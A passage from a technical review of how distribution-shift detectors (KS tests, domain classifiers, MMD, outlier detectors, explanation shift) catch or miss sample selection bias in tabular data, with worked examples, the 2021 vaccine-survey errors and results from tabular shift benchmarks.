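Suppose there are 20 features with variance 1, every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and selection again removes half the rows. The standard deviation of the first principal component falls by 27%, but that of each feature falls by only 14%. The KS gap is 0.075 for the component and 0.037 for a single feature. Keeping 80% of the variance, as Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt did, takes 12 components. With 1,000 rows, the threshold is then 0.079, compared with 0.082 for tests on the 20 features. Tests on the components would catch this bias in roughly half of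 all samples, and tests on the features would catch it much less often.

PCA has combined a contraction shared by many features into one test. Running fewer tests can't fully explain its advantage, because Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt used as many random projections as principal components, and random projection did no better than per-feature tests. The choice of directions seems to matter more than the number of tests.

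The columns' units may also have helped PCA. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt filled in missing values and encoded the categories, but they didn't rescale the columns. If they also measured distance from the mean in the original units, the columns with large numbers would have largely determined the selection. Those columns would also have dominated the first components, so PCA would have tested little else and needed only a small correction for multiple tests. Nobody has tested either explanation, and PCA's lead is itself uncertain.

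### The best a domain classifier can do

A domain classifier of a suitable type has no such blind spot for relations between features, but the overlap between the two distributions limits its accuracy. Let A be the set of rows that the classifier assigns to the target data. With equal numbers of source and target rows, its expected accuracy is

½ · P_target(A) + ½ · (1 − P_source(A)) = ½ + ½ · (P_target(A) − P_source(A)).

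The difference in the last bracket can't exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest such difference for any set of rows. A classifier reaches that limit by assigning to the target every kind of row that is more common there, which under selection means the rows with an above-average chance of inclusion. So

best accuracy = ½ + ½ · total variation distance.

*Mimic and Classify* (2018) states the same result in terms of the error rate and describes it as well known. In the matching example, 75% of target rows match, compared with 50% of source rows. The distance is 0.25 and the best accuracy is 62.5%.

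*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) shows that if there is no shift, the classifier's accuracy on n held-out rows is approximately normal with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). With 1,000 held-out rows, the alarm threshold is 52.6%. An ideal classifier would therefore catch the matching example practically every time. But if a single feature's standard deviation shrank to 0.9, the ideal classifier's accuracy would be 52.5%, and it would miss the shift about half the time.

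When joint subsampling removes half the rows, the best accuracy a domain classifier can reach is 66% with one feature, 63% with two, 58% with five and 54% with 20. With 20 features and 1,000 held-out rows, an ideal classifier would still detect the shift in about 86% of samples, because it can combine small changes in all the features. Per-feature KS tests would need tens of thousands of rows. Yet the domain classifier in the benchmark detected joint subsampling only 10% of the time. This may be partly because the bias was milder than in this example, but real classifiers also perform worse than an ideal one.

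#### Learning from half the data

Setting rows aside for training leaves fewer for testing, which raises the accuracy a classifier needs to trigger an alarm. With 1,000 source and 1,000 target rows, that threshold is 52.6%. It would be 51.8% if the classification rule were already known, because all 2,000 rows could then be used for testing.

The larger problem is that the learned rule is imperfect. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) uses a formula for the accuracy of a linear classifier on normally distributed features that differ only in their means. Selection can only approximate such a shift, but the formula shows how extra features lower the classifier's accuracy. Suppose one feature's mean moves by 0.2 standard deviations and the classifier learns from 500 rows of each dataset. The best possible accuracy is 54.0%. The formula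 gives 53.8% if that feature is the only one, 52.3% if there are 20 features and 51.2% if there are 100. In the last two cases the expected accuracy is below the alarm threshold, although the shift hasn't changed.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the resulting trade-off. A simple classifier needs little training data, which leaves more rows for the test, but it misses complicated patterns that a flexible one could learn from more rows. A classifier can be too simple to detect joint subsampling. For example, logistic regression on the original features effectively cannot detect a contraction around an unchanged mean.

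#### Counting only right and wrong guesses

Ignoring the classifier's confidence matters most when selection affects a small group strongly. Suppose a group makes up 1% of source rows and 4% of target rows, and nothing else changes. The best classifier assigns that group to the target and everyone else to the source, so its accuracy is only 51.5%. With 500 held-out rows from each dataset, a binomial test on accuracy will almost always miss the bias. But the classifier assigns about 20 target rows and about five source rows to the target, and comparing those two counts would detect the bias more than four times in five.

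Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023) proved in *Minimax optimal testing by classification* that, for several broad classes of distributions, tests based on a classifier's yes-or-no guesses need nearly as few rows as any test could in the worst case, apart from constant factors. They had expected such guesses to waste a lot of information. But for some of these classes of distributions, the classifier has to assign very few rows to one side, as in the example of the small group. Analysts normally train classifiers for accuracy, and Gerber and colleagues point out that this doesn't necessarily give the most powerful test.

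Ramdas and colleagues also found that a classifier test can match the best possible test up to a constant factor. By their formulas, the constant is about 2.5 when a shift in means is small relative to the number of features. The classifier test then needs about 2.5 times as many rows, which matters to someone with 1,000. This figure includes the loss from splitting the data and the loss from counting only whether each guess is right or wrong.

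### Kernel tests

Kernel tests such as MMD can detect any change in P(x) if the kernel is suitable, but the standard version is weak against changes in spread. Song and Chen (2020), in *Generalized kernel two-sample tests*, compared samples of 50 rows, each with 50 normally distributed features. MMD detected the shift in 91% of runs when every mean moved by 0.21, but in only 7%, barely above its false-alarm rate, when every variance rose by 10% instead. Adding a 4% rise in variance to the shift in means lowered the detection rate slightly, to 89%.

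MMD can miss a change in spread because the terms in its formula partly cancel. If the target rows are less spread out, they lie closer to each other, but also closer to the source rows. When only the spread changes, the average squared distance between a source row and a target row is exactly halfway between the averages within the two datasets. If similarity fell linearly with squared distance, the terms would cancel completely and MMD would be zero, so MMD can detect the change only through the curvature of the kernel.

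Most of the change in similarity cancels out of the squared MMD when a table has many independent features and most pairs of rows are about equally far apart. Suppose the kernel gives two typical source rows a similarity of 0.368, and selection shrinks every standard deviation to 0.9 of its original value. Similarity is then 0.077 higher between two target rows and 0.037 higher between a source row and a target row. The squared MMD is 0.077 minus twice 0.037, or about 0.004 before rounding the inputs.

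Song and Chen address this by looking at the two within-dataset similarities separately, so that a rise in one can't offset a fall in the other. In their simulations, the new test was about as good as MMD at detecting shifts in means and much better at detecting changes in variance. It looks well suited to joint subsampling, which contracts the target data, but they didn't test it on selection bias.

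Extra features also weaken kernel tests. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) shows that MMD shrinks towards zero as features are added, even when the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions stays the same.

*Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022) finds that MMD detects only differences in the means and in the total variance if the number of rows grows more slowly than the square root of the number of features. MMD would then miss a selection that changes only correlations. This result holds in the limit and gives no exact cut-off, but most tables have far more rows than the square root of their number of features, which is only about 17 for 300 features. For moderately many features, *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) finds that a version of MMD scaled by its estimated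 standard error has high power.

The simulations by Tan and colleagues also suggest that the tests can detect these biases but have low power. With 100 features and only 100 target rows, a permutation test based on MMD missed correlations of 0.05 to 0.08 in about 90% of runs. A version that averaged MMD over batches, with 10,000 target rows in total, missed a correlation of 0.05 in 63% of runs but one of 0.07 in only 3%.

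### Outlier detectors

Outlier detectors have nothing unusual to detect in a sample selected from the source population, because every row in it is ordinary. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt set outlier detection aside as a separate problem, so this conclusion comes from the selection formula rather than from measured detection rates.

The formula implies that selection can make outliers, like any other kind of row, at most 1/P(s=1) times as common. If a detector flags 1% of the population and selection keeps 60% of the rows, the detector can flag at most 1.7% of the sample, even if selection keeps every flagged row.

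Joint subsampling reduces the number of outliers because it removes extreme rows first. Suppose a detector flags the 1% of rows with the most extreme values of one normal feature. If subsampling shrinks that feature's standard deviation from 1 to 0.9, the detector flags only 0.4%. A monitor that raises an alarm only when outliers become more common will miss this change, and the biased sample will look cleaner than the population. With 1,000 rows, the expected number of outliers falls from ten to four, which even a test that also checks for decreases would usually miss.

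Tests on the features can still detect selection bias when it excluded part of the population from the source data altogether. For example, a bank might approve only applicants with a credit score above 600, train a model on them and then apply it to everyone. A simple range check will find every applicant below 600, because their scores lie outside the range of the training data. Tasche describes this as target data containing events that were impossible in the source data. Most methods for correcting a shift assume this never happens.

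Even in this case, the excluded region has to look unusual to be detected. If a survey reached only people under 30 and over 60, a 45-year-old would be new to the model but close to the average age, so a detector that flags extreme values would miss them. A partial exclusion is also harder to detect. If the bank had approved one in ten applicants scoring below 600, such people would be rare in the training data but not new, and their growing share would be only a change in proportions.

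## Which selection biases are invisible without labels?

Testing whole rows, and collecting enough of them, fixes most of the detectors' blind spots. This works when selection has changed the joint distribution of the features, even if each feature and the model's predictions look the same on their own. Some selection biases don't change the joint distribution, and no label-free detector can find those, however many rows it has.

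### A selection that leaves the features alone

Suppose the chance of inclusion, averaged over the labels, is the same number c at every x, so that P(s=1|x) = c. Then c is also the share of the whole population that gets in, P(s=1). Putting both into the selection formula gives

P(x|s=1) = P(x) · P(s=1|x) / P(s=1) = P(x) · c/c = P(x).

A label-free detector uses only the source data, the model, the features of the target rows and perhaps some random numbers. Suppose one set of target rows is drawn at random from the population, and another of the same size is drawn with a selection bias that leaves the distribution of the features unchanged. The detector's inputs have the same distribution in both cases, and so does anything it computes from them, including the model's predictions, the p-value and the decision to raise an alarm. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore flags the bias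 5% of the time, regardless of the number of target rows.

The converse also holds. If P(s=1|x) varies with x, then P(x) changes, and a suitable test will find the change given enough rows.

The 1,000-row population from the first section can illustrate such a bias. Half the rows have x=1. The label is positive for 60% of those rows and 20% of the rest.

| | x=1, y=1 | x=1, y=0 | x=0, y=1 | x=0, y=0 |
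|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows in the population | 300 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Chance of inclusion | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Rows in the sample | 210 | 40 | 90 | 160 |

Each group of 500 shrinks to 250, because 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 both equal 0.5. The distribution of x is therefore unchanged. But P(y=1|x=1) rises from 0.60 to 0.84, P(y=1|x=0) from 0.20 to 0.36, and the overall share of positive labels from 40% to 60%. The distribution of x within each class also changes, so this is neither covariate shift nor label shift.

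A model that gives the correct probabilities for the population, 0.6 and 0.2, would predict 40% positive rows in this sample, but the actual share would be 60%. This bias is easy to find with labels. Comparing 100 labelled rows from the sample with 100 from the population would detect it about 80% of the time.

The only visible sign of such a bias is a drop in the number of rows. A clinic that expects 1,000 patients and sees 500 may suspect a problem, but the detectors compare distributions rather than counts, and patient numbers can fall for many harmless reasons.

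Recent papers on related problems find the same limit. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs two target populations with identical features but different labels, so any rule that doesn't use labels behaves identically on both. Extra unlabelled rows only make the estimate of P(x) more precise, and P(x) is the same in both populations.

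### How the balance comes about

When no one controls the selection, an exact balance is usually a coincidence. There are two ways to get close to one without relying on luck.

Selection on the label is hard to detect without labels when the features only weakly predict the label. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which x and y are independent, so selection on the label does not change the distribution of the features. Complete independence is rare where detectors are used, but weakly predictive features are common.

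More importantly, people often create this balance on purpose. The earlier sample, selected on the label, has 330 rows with x=1 and 210 with x=0. An analyst who knows that half the population has x=1 might randomly discard 120 of the 330 or give all 330 less weight. The feature column then matches the population, but neither adjustment systematically changes the share of positive labels within each group. P(y=1|x) stays at 0.82 for x=1 and 0.43 for x=0, when the true values are 0.60 and 0.20. The overall share of positive labels falls from 67% to 62%, still far above the true 40%. That corrects only about a sixth of the error in the overall share, and a detector that checks only the features can no longer find the bias.

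In this example, the chance of inclusion is the product of a factor that depends on y and a factor that depends on x, which makes it a factorizable joint shift. Tasche showed in 2022 that unlabelled target data don't fully determine such a shift. The example suggests this is because the factor for x can cancel the effect of the factor for y on the feature distribution. Survey organizations routinely make adjustments like this with quotas or demographic weights.

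### How much of a shift the features contain

The discussion of output-based detectors split mutual information into two terms, I(Z; X,Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X), where Z marks which dataset a row came from. A label-free detector has access only to the first term on the right, which measures how much of the shift unlabelled data can show. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) states the same identity with the selection indicator in place of Z.

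The table shows the split for the three biased samples from the first section and the balanced one above, with equal numbers of source and target rows. Values are in bits, and one bit would mean that every row can be identified as source or target.

| Selection | From the features, I(Z; X) | Added by the label, I(Z; Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|
| On x only | 0.049 | 0 |
| On y only | 0.009 | 0.043 |
| On both, unbalanced | 0.026 | 0.025 |
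| On both, balanced | 0 | 0.038 |

All four biases are similar in total size, between 0.038 and 0.052 bits, but the share that a label-free detector can detect ranges from all to none. For selection on y, that share is only about a sixth, which is one reason label shift was so hard to detect in the benchmark by Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt.

Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, tested the extreme case on Covertype, a table of forest plots labelled by tree cover, by swapping two easily confused labels in a region that held 22% of the rows. Every measure based on the features stayed at exactly zero, while a comparison that used the labels detected the change at nine standard errors. Relabelling isn't selection, but a detector without labels would also miss selection that left the distribution of features unchanged.

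Oda also points out that the two terms cannot sum to more than one bit, so a large value of one limits the other. If the features separate the two datasets almost perfectly, few values of x occur in both, and labels can be compared only at those values. A small second term is then inconclusive even with every label available.

### An alarm does not reveal whether the label mattered

Selection that depends on both features and label usually changes P(x), so a good detector will correctly raise an alarm. But the alarm doesn't indicate whether P(y|x) has also changed, which matters most for deciding what to do next.

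In the unbalanced sample from the first section, rows with x=1 and y=1 were selected with probability 0.9 and all others with probability 0.3. This gave 480 rows, of which 330 had x=1. A selection process that ignored the label and kept rows with probability 0.66 if x=1 and 0.30 if x=0 would also give 330 rows with x=1 and 150 with x=0. The two samples have identical unlabelled data, but 63% of the rows are positive in the first and 48% in the second.

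The same construction works for any selection. Replacing each row's chance of inclusion with the average chance at its x gives a pure covariate shift with exactly the same features and the same number of rows. No test on the features can therefore distinguish a selection that depends on the label from its matching covariate shift. An analyst who responds to the alarm by correcting for covariate shift may be badly wrong if the selection actually depends on the label. The strength of the alarm doesn't show whether it does. In the table of information, selection on x has the largest feature term of the four and a label term of zero.

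What an alarm implies about the labels therefore depends on the analyst's assumptions. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) explains that under label shift, where P(x|y) is fixed, any change in P(x) proves that P(y) has changed, regardless of the model's accuracy. If P(x|y) may also have changed, a change in P(x) does not prove that P(y) has.

Unlabelled data can sometimes refute such an assumption. If 80% of the target rows had x=1, pure label shift would be impossible, because even among positive rows only 75% have x=1. But passing this check doesn't confirm the assumption, because a covariate shift that produces the same distribution of x always passes too.

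### The parallel with missing data

Statisticians encountered this problem earlier as missing values. When a bank has labels only for the applicants it approved, the other labels are "missing at random" if approval depended only on the features, and "missing not at random" otherwise.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that observed data alone are not enough to determine whether values are missing at random or not at random. The proof splits any fitted model in which values are missing not at random into two parts. The first part describes the observed values and the pattern of what is missing. The second describes the missing values given the observed ones, and it can't be checked against the data. Replacing the second part with the one that "missing at random" requires produces a model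 that fits the observed data exactly as well, because the fit depends only on the first part.

For the bank, the replacement means assuming that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with the same features. The balanced example shows how wrong this assumption can be. The actual population is 40% positive, but an analyst with labels for the 500 sampled rows and features for all 1,000 would have data that fit perfectly with a population that is 60% positive and had half its rows selected by coin toss.

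Molenberghs and colleagues argue that the tests some statisticians use to check whether data are missing at random are valid only if the particular alternative model is true. They add that the data can support that model only by showing that it fits the observed values. Hein makes a similar complaint about econometricians' parametric models of selection, whose assumptions often look doubtful for real data.

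Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a survey taken about a month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia. Many people answered "don't know". Counting all of those answers as "no" gives 69% for the share who would turn out and vote for independence, and counting them all as "yes" gives 90%. Models that assumed the answers were missing at random gave 88% or 89%, and a model that assumed otherwise gave 78%. The actual share was 88.5%. They take this as support for making "missing at random" the main analysis, which seems reasonable for that survey. But the plebiscite result was needed to show that the assumption worked well there, and one success is weak evidence about other datasets.

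### What unlabelled data can bound

The missing labels can't take just any values, and this sometimes gives useful limits. Hein derives one in the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, without assuming anything about how selection worked. Here the source data are the biased sample, with labels, and the target data are the population. The rows at a given x are partly included and partly left out, so

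P(y=1|x) = P(y=1|x,s=1) · P(s=1|x) + P(y=1|x,s=0) · P(s=0|x).

The only unknown on the right is P(y=1|x,s=0), the share of positive labels among the rows left out, which must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives a lower and an upper limit, and the difference between them is the share of rows left out.

In the balanced example, half the rows are missing at each x. The sample's 0.84 then implies only that P(y=1|x=1) lies between 0.42 and 0.92, and the sample's 0.36 puts P(y=1|x=0) between 0.18 and 0.68. Both intervals contain the truth, and neither settles which label is more likely. If selection had kept 80% of the rows with x=1 and the sample still showed 0.84, the interval would be 0.67 to 0.87, and a positive prediction would be safe whatever the selection depended on. This can only happen where more than half the rows get in. (The chapter's text prints that inequality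 the wrong way round, but its formulas are right.)

The bound also requires P(s=1), the share of the population that was included. Comparing features gives only the ratio of P(x|s=1) to P(x), and the same ratio could result from including most of the population or hardly any of it. A bank knows this share because it has a file on every applicant. The organizers of a medical study may know the makeup of the population they want to treat but not how many people declined to take part.

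Tasche examined two exact formulas for recovering the population's P(y|x) from a biased sample and concluded that both have limited practical use because they need the labels of the rows left out. Knowing the overall class proportions helps, but not enough. Oda built artificial versions of the Adult census data in which each row received a label suited to another row chosen at random. The features and the class proportions stayed the same, so comparing them did not reveal that the relation between features and label was gone.

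Someone monitoring a model is more concerned with how much its accuracy could have changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) argue in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* that this cannot be determined without further assumptions. If the features have the same distribution in source and target data, a method that uses only features should estimate no change in accuracy, even though the labels could be anything.

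Selection narrows the range of possible accuracies a little, because it can only remove rows. Suppose the population is the source and selection keeps half the rows at each x. A model that predicts y=1 whenever x=1 is right for 70% of the population. Its accuracy on the selected rows can be anywhere from 40%, if selection keeps as many of its mistakes as possible, to 100%, if selection removes them all. The feature distribution is the same in every case.

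### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States are a real example of this. The features are demographic columns, the label is whether a person has had a first dose, and s is whether the person responded. Unusually, the true share of positive labels is available, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses.

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares the CDC's vaccination count with two large surveys. The survey by the Delphi research group and Facebook had about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 per wave. By May 2021, the Delphi-Facebook survey was overestimating uptake by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14. The Delphi-Facebook estimate was 70% vaccinated, against the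 CDC's 53% (Harvard Gazette, *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say*, 2021). Even if the CDC's count was off by 5%, the errors were at least 14 and 11 points.

The Household Pulse is the closest real counterpart to the balanced example. In late March, people with no more than a high-school education made up 14% of its raw sample but 39% of US adults, and people with postgraduate degrees made up 26% of the sample but 11% of adults. Any per-feature test would have flagged this bias. The Census Bureau then weighted the responses by education, age, sex, race, state and household size, which brought the two education figures to 39% and 13%. The weighted racial makeup was also within about two points of the population's. The survey's 14-point error was not visible in these education and race figures.

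The weights had corrected the selection on demographics but not the selection on vaccination within each demographic group. This remaining selection grew, and the error rose from only a few points in January throughout the spring, while the weights kept the demographic profile constant.

A detector would have caught the education gap in the Facebook survey, but that gap was only part of the problem. The survey's weights covered age and gender but not education or race, so even after weighting, people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of the sample instead of 39%. Bradley and colleagues expect that correcting this would have brought the estimate closer to the truth, but the Household Pulse corrected for education and race and was still far off.

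A third survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 responses per wave but was much more accurate. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its March waves using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points. The Facebook survey was 11 points too high at the time. Both samples had been adjusted for age and gender, and the adjusted data on those two variables did not show which sample was more accurate.

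The dependence on the label didn't have to be strong in absolute terms. Bradley and colleagues use an exact formula for the error of an unweighted average:

error = (correlation of s and y) · √((N − n)/n) · (standard deviation of y),

where N is the size of the population and n the size of the sample. With about 255 million US adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32. A correlation of roughly 0.01 between responding and being vaccinated is then enough for an error of 17 points. By the same reasoning, Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. Hein's bound is no help at this scale. When 99.9% of the population is left out, a sample with 70% vaccinated is compatible with any true figure between 0.07% and 99.97%.

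The formula captures every source of error, so some of the gap may come from people misreporting their vaccination rather than from selection. And the bias was invisible only in the columns the surveys had. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and rural residence played a part. Neither large survey recorded partisanship, and Census agencies aren't allowed to ask about it. If the surveys had recorded it, and there were a reliable population figure to compare it with, part of the hidden bias would have been detectable as a change in the features.

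Surveys in India show the same contrast between visible and invisible bias. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found that the Facebook survey there overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average. Its weighted sample was 66% male and 74% college-educated, compared with national figures of 52% and 13%, so the bias was easy to see in its features. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week matched the census to within a point on gender, education and urban residence, but still overestimated vaccination by 14 points on average.

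Such surveys can err in either direction, so analysts can't assume that they overestimate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for adults under 60. By more than chance would explain, 24 were too high and five were too low. The direction seems to have changed over time, since seven of the eight surveys that began before July 2021 gave figures below the official rate.

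## What do other tabular studies say about detection and harm?

Analysts could check the vaccine surveys against a count of doses. Researchers who study shift detectors rarely have a comparable count, so they usually create the shifts themselves, and their results depend on which shifts they create.

### The shifts in *Failing Loudly*

Much of the case for soft black-box detection comes from *Failing Loudly*, an image study in which Rabanser and colleagues found it the best method overall. But the shifts they tested included very little selection bias.

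Of the ten shifts in the main experiments, seven only alter the images and two combine altered images with missing classes. The remaining one, knock-out, removes 10%, 50% or all of the images in one class.

Knock-out is the only pure selection bias among these shifts, and it selects on the label. With 1,000 target images, the soft version detected knock-out in 40% of runs, compared with 97% for the strongest rotation and zoom. Some of those misses were unavoidable, because removing a tenth of one of the ten classes lowers that class's share only from 10% to 9.1%. But even with 10,000 images, the soft version detected knock-out in only 70% of runs. Its good average therefore comes mostly from altered images, which selection cannot produce, so that average is no reason to doubt the 4% detection rate for joint subsampling in the 2021 tabular benchmark.

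In a smaller experiment in the same study, Rabanser and colleagues did select on a feature, the camera angle. They used COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from many angles. Photographs from 0° to 175° were the source data, and those from 180° to 355° were the target data. Their detectors found the difference, which did not hurt the classifier's accuracy. But this selection is extreme because the source and target data have no camera angle in common, so the result is weak evidence about selection that only makes some rows rarer.

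Pullu and colleagues replicated the study's per-feature tests, random projection and MMD, but not its black-box detectors, so their replication doesn't affect the case for monitoring the model's outputs.

### The Trendyol experiment

The Trendyol table that Pullu and colleagues used comes from the company's recommendation system. It had no real labels, so they constructed some from its columns. The label first depended on a measure of visual similarity, but from a chosen point onward it depended on textual similarity in some rows, while the features stayed the same. This simulates conditional shift rather than selection bias, so the detectors needed the constructed label as well as the features.

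Pullu and colleagues cut the table into 50 consecutive blocks and compared each with a fixed source sample. For strong shifts, which changed between 5% and 10% of all labels, the kernel test with random Fourier features flagged 95% of the shifted blocks when the change was sudden, 71% when it was gradual and 83% when it came and went. The test caught none of the weak shifts, which changed less than 0.6% of labels. Each scenario ran only once, with at most 21 shifted blocks, so these rates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the 71% runs from 50% to 86%.

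The per-feature KS test flagged every block because of two columns of identification numbers. To limit computation, the test compared the first 10,000 rows of the source table with the first 20,000 rows of each block. The KS statistic, D, was about 0.20 in these two columns, while the simulated change in the label column produced a D of only about 0.06.

Pullu and colleagues leave open whether the cause was the sampling or the large number of distinct values, which reached 5.9 million in one column. The sampling seems more likely, because having more distinct values doesn't increase the D that chance produces. For samples this large, the alarm threshold is only about 0.02, even after correcting for 11 columns. A D of 0.20 therefore means that the rows came from different distributions, which can easily happen when someone takes the first rows of a table instead of a random sample.

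So the KS test detected a selection bias in the monitor's own sampling. This detection counted as a false alarm because nobody had simulated a shift in those blocks. The label column's D of 0.06 was also above the threshold, so the test might have worked if Pullu and colleagues had dropped the two identification columns or sampled rows at random.

The comparison also favoured the kernel test, because Pullu and colleagues set its threshold using blocks they knew to be unshifted, so it already allowed for ordinary differences between blocks. An exact version of MMD, which used small samples and had no such adjustment, raised false alarms on 98.4% of the unshifted blocks. The study is good evidence that thresholds and sampling matter, but weaker evidence that kernel tests are better than per-feature tests.

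### Explanation shift and unseen groups

A detector can also use the reasons for a model's predictions. Mougan and colleagues calculate Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features. If a loan model gives an applicant a score of 0.7 and the average score is 0.5, the Shapley values might credit income with +0.3 and age with −0.1. A domain classifier then tries to use these contributions to tell source rows from target rows. They call it an explanation shift when the contributions are distributed differently in the two datasets.

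A row's contributions add up to its prediction minus the average prediction, so the prediction can be recovered from them. Computing the contributions takes only the model and the features. By the data-processing inequality, the contributions show at least as much of a shift as the predictions and at most as much as the features.

A detector that uses feature contributions would catch the bias in the earlier credit example. Changes in income and savings cancelled out in the predictions, but each feature's contribution would still change. The method still misses selection on a feature the model ignores, because that feature's contribution is always zero.

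Contributions can also reveal a change in how features relate to each other. In one test by Mougan and colleagues, the label was roughly the product of two features, and the correlation between them rose from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 rows in each dataset, KS tests on the features did not detect the change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but KS tests on the contributions did (both p < 10⁻¹⁴⁷).

In a similar test, they gradually raised the correlation and checked how closely each measure of shift followed it. A domain classifier trained on the contributions followed it with a correlation coefficient of 0.99, compared with 0.18 for one trained on the features. But both classifiers were logistic regressions, and a random forest might have done much better on the features.

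The experiment closest to sample selection bias uses the Adult census data. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on white people only, then applied it to new data with a growing share of people from another group, such as Black people. The training data are the biased sample, unlike in the 2021 benchmark. Selection depended on race, which was not among the features, so it could have changed P(y|x) as well as P(x).

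The table shows how closely each measure of shift followed the share of rows from the missing group, for two types of model. A correlation of 1 would mean the measure rose in exact proportion to that share.

| What the detector compares | Logistic regression | Gradient-boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Features, by KS test | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Contributions, by domain classifier | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, by KS test | 0.97 | 0.96 |
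| Features, by domain classifier | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, by domain classifier | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Order of feature importance | 0.37 | 0.81 |

Simple KS tests on the features did as well as the new method, and KS tests on the predictions were nearly as good. These results are more favorable to output-based detectors than those of the 2021 benchmark. Leaving out a racial group changes several features that an income model uses, so the predictions change too.

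But these correlations don't show how often a detector would catch the shift. A measure that rose in a straight line from 0.500 to 0.510 as the missing group's share grew would correlate perfectly with that share, yet a detector might never distinguish the rise from chance. Mougan and colleagues also report the AUC of the domain classifier on the contributions, which is the probability that it ranks a random target row above a random source row. Across 42 combinations of model and classifier, the AUC was between 0.52 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. A shift of that size takes many rows to detect, and they report no false-alarm rates that would show how many.

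The choice of model also mattered. With decision trees only one or two levels deep, the detector found no shift, probably because such small trees use very few features. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* extends the experiment to four datasets and again compares the contributions with the order of feature importance, which was unstable there too.

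### Which shifts occur in real tables

Researchers designed the shifts in all of these experiments. Two benchmarks from 2023 instead collect differences that already exist between groups, places or years. Both measure how much accuracy models lose, but not how often detectors raise an alarm.

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (WhyShift), Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared 22 algorithms in more than 86,000 configurations on five datasets about income, health insurance, moving house, taxi trips and traffic accidents. They trained each model on data from one place or year and tested it on data from another.

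To find out why accuracy fell, they used a method that reweights the source and target rows until both have the same feature distribution. This shared distribution gives the most weight to kinds of rows that are common in both datasets. If accuracy still differs after reweighting, that difference comes from a change in P(y|x), and the rest of the loss comes from a change in P(x). The method needs labels for both datasets.

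The table shows the results for eight pairs of datasets, using the best configuration of XGBoost, a widely used type of gradient-boosted trees.

| Source and target data | Accuracy lost, in points | Share due to P(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
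| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, younger to older people (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% |

Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs. The paper's introduction attributes the loss mainly to changes in P(y|x) in 80% of these pairs, while a later passage gives 87%. Both figures exclude pairs with smaller losses, so changes in P(y|x) may not be the most common kind of shift overall.

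The pairs are also relevant to selection bias. A company that trains a model on Californians and uses it across the United States has a sample selected by place of residence. If the table has no column for residence, or for whatever makes Californians different, the selection can change P(y|x).

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing columns are the usual reason for such changes. In one case study, they added a column on English ability to the income data, and the loss of accuracy from California to Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. They present this as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis, but it suggests that much of the apparent change in P(y|x) was a change in a missing feature. A label-free detector could have found that change only with the extra column.

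In unlabelled monitoring, the size of an alarm is a poor guide to the harm. Californians and Puerto Ricans differ in many features, so a test on the features would very likely raise an alarm. But by the estimate in the table, only about a tenth of the lost accuracy came from differences in those features, so correcting for covariate shift would leave most of the loss in place.

For the second benchmark, described in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 prediction tasks and split each by a characteristic such as school, region or type of insurance. They trained models on one side of the split and tested them on both. The best-tuned tree models were between 1 and 34 points less accurate on the side they weren't trained on, with a median drop of 5 points.

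Some of the splits resemble selection in practice. A model of home-equity loan repayment lost 23 points when the data were split by estimated risk, which is similar to a bank's problem with rejected applicants. A model of hospital readmission lost 6 points when the data were split by how patients were admitted. A model of income lost only about 1 point between regions, far less than from California to Puerto Rico, so the harm depends heavily on which groups the sample leaves out.

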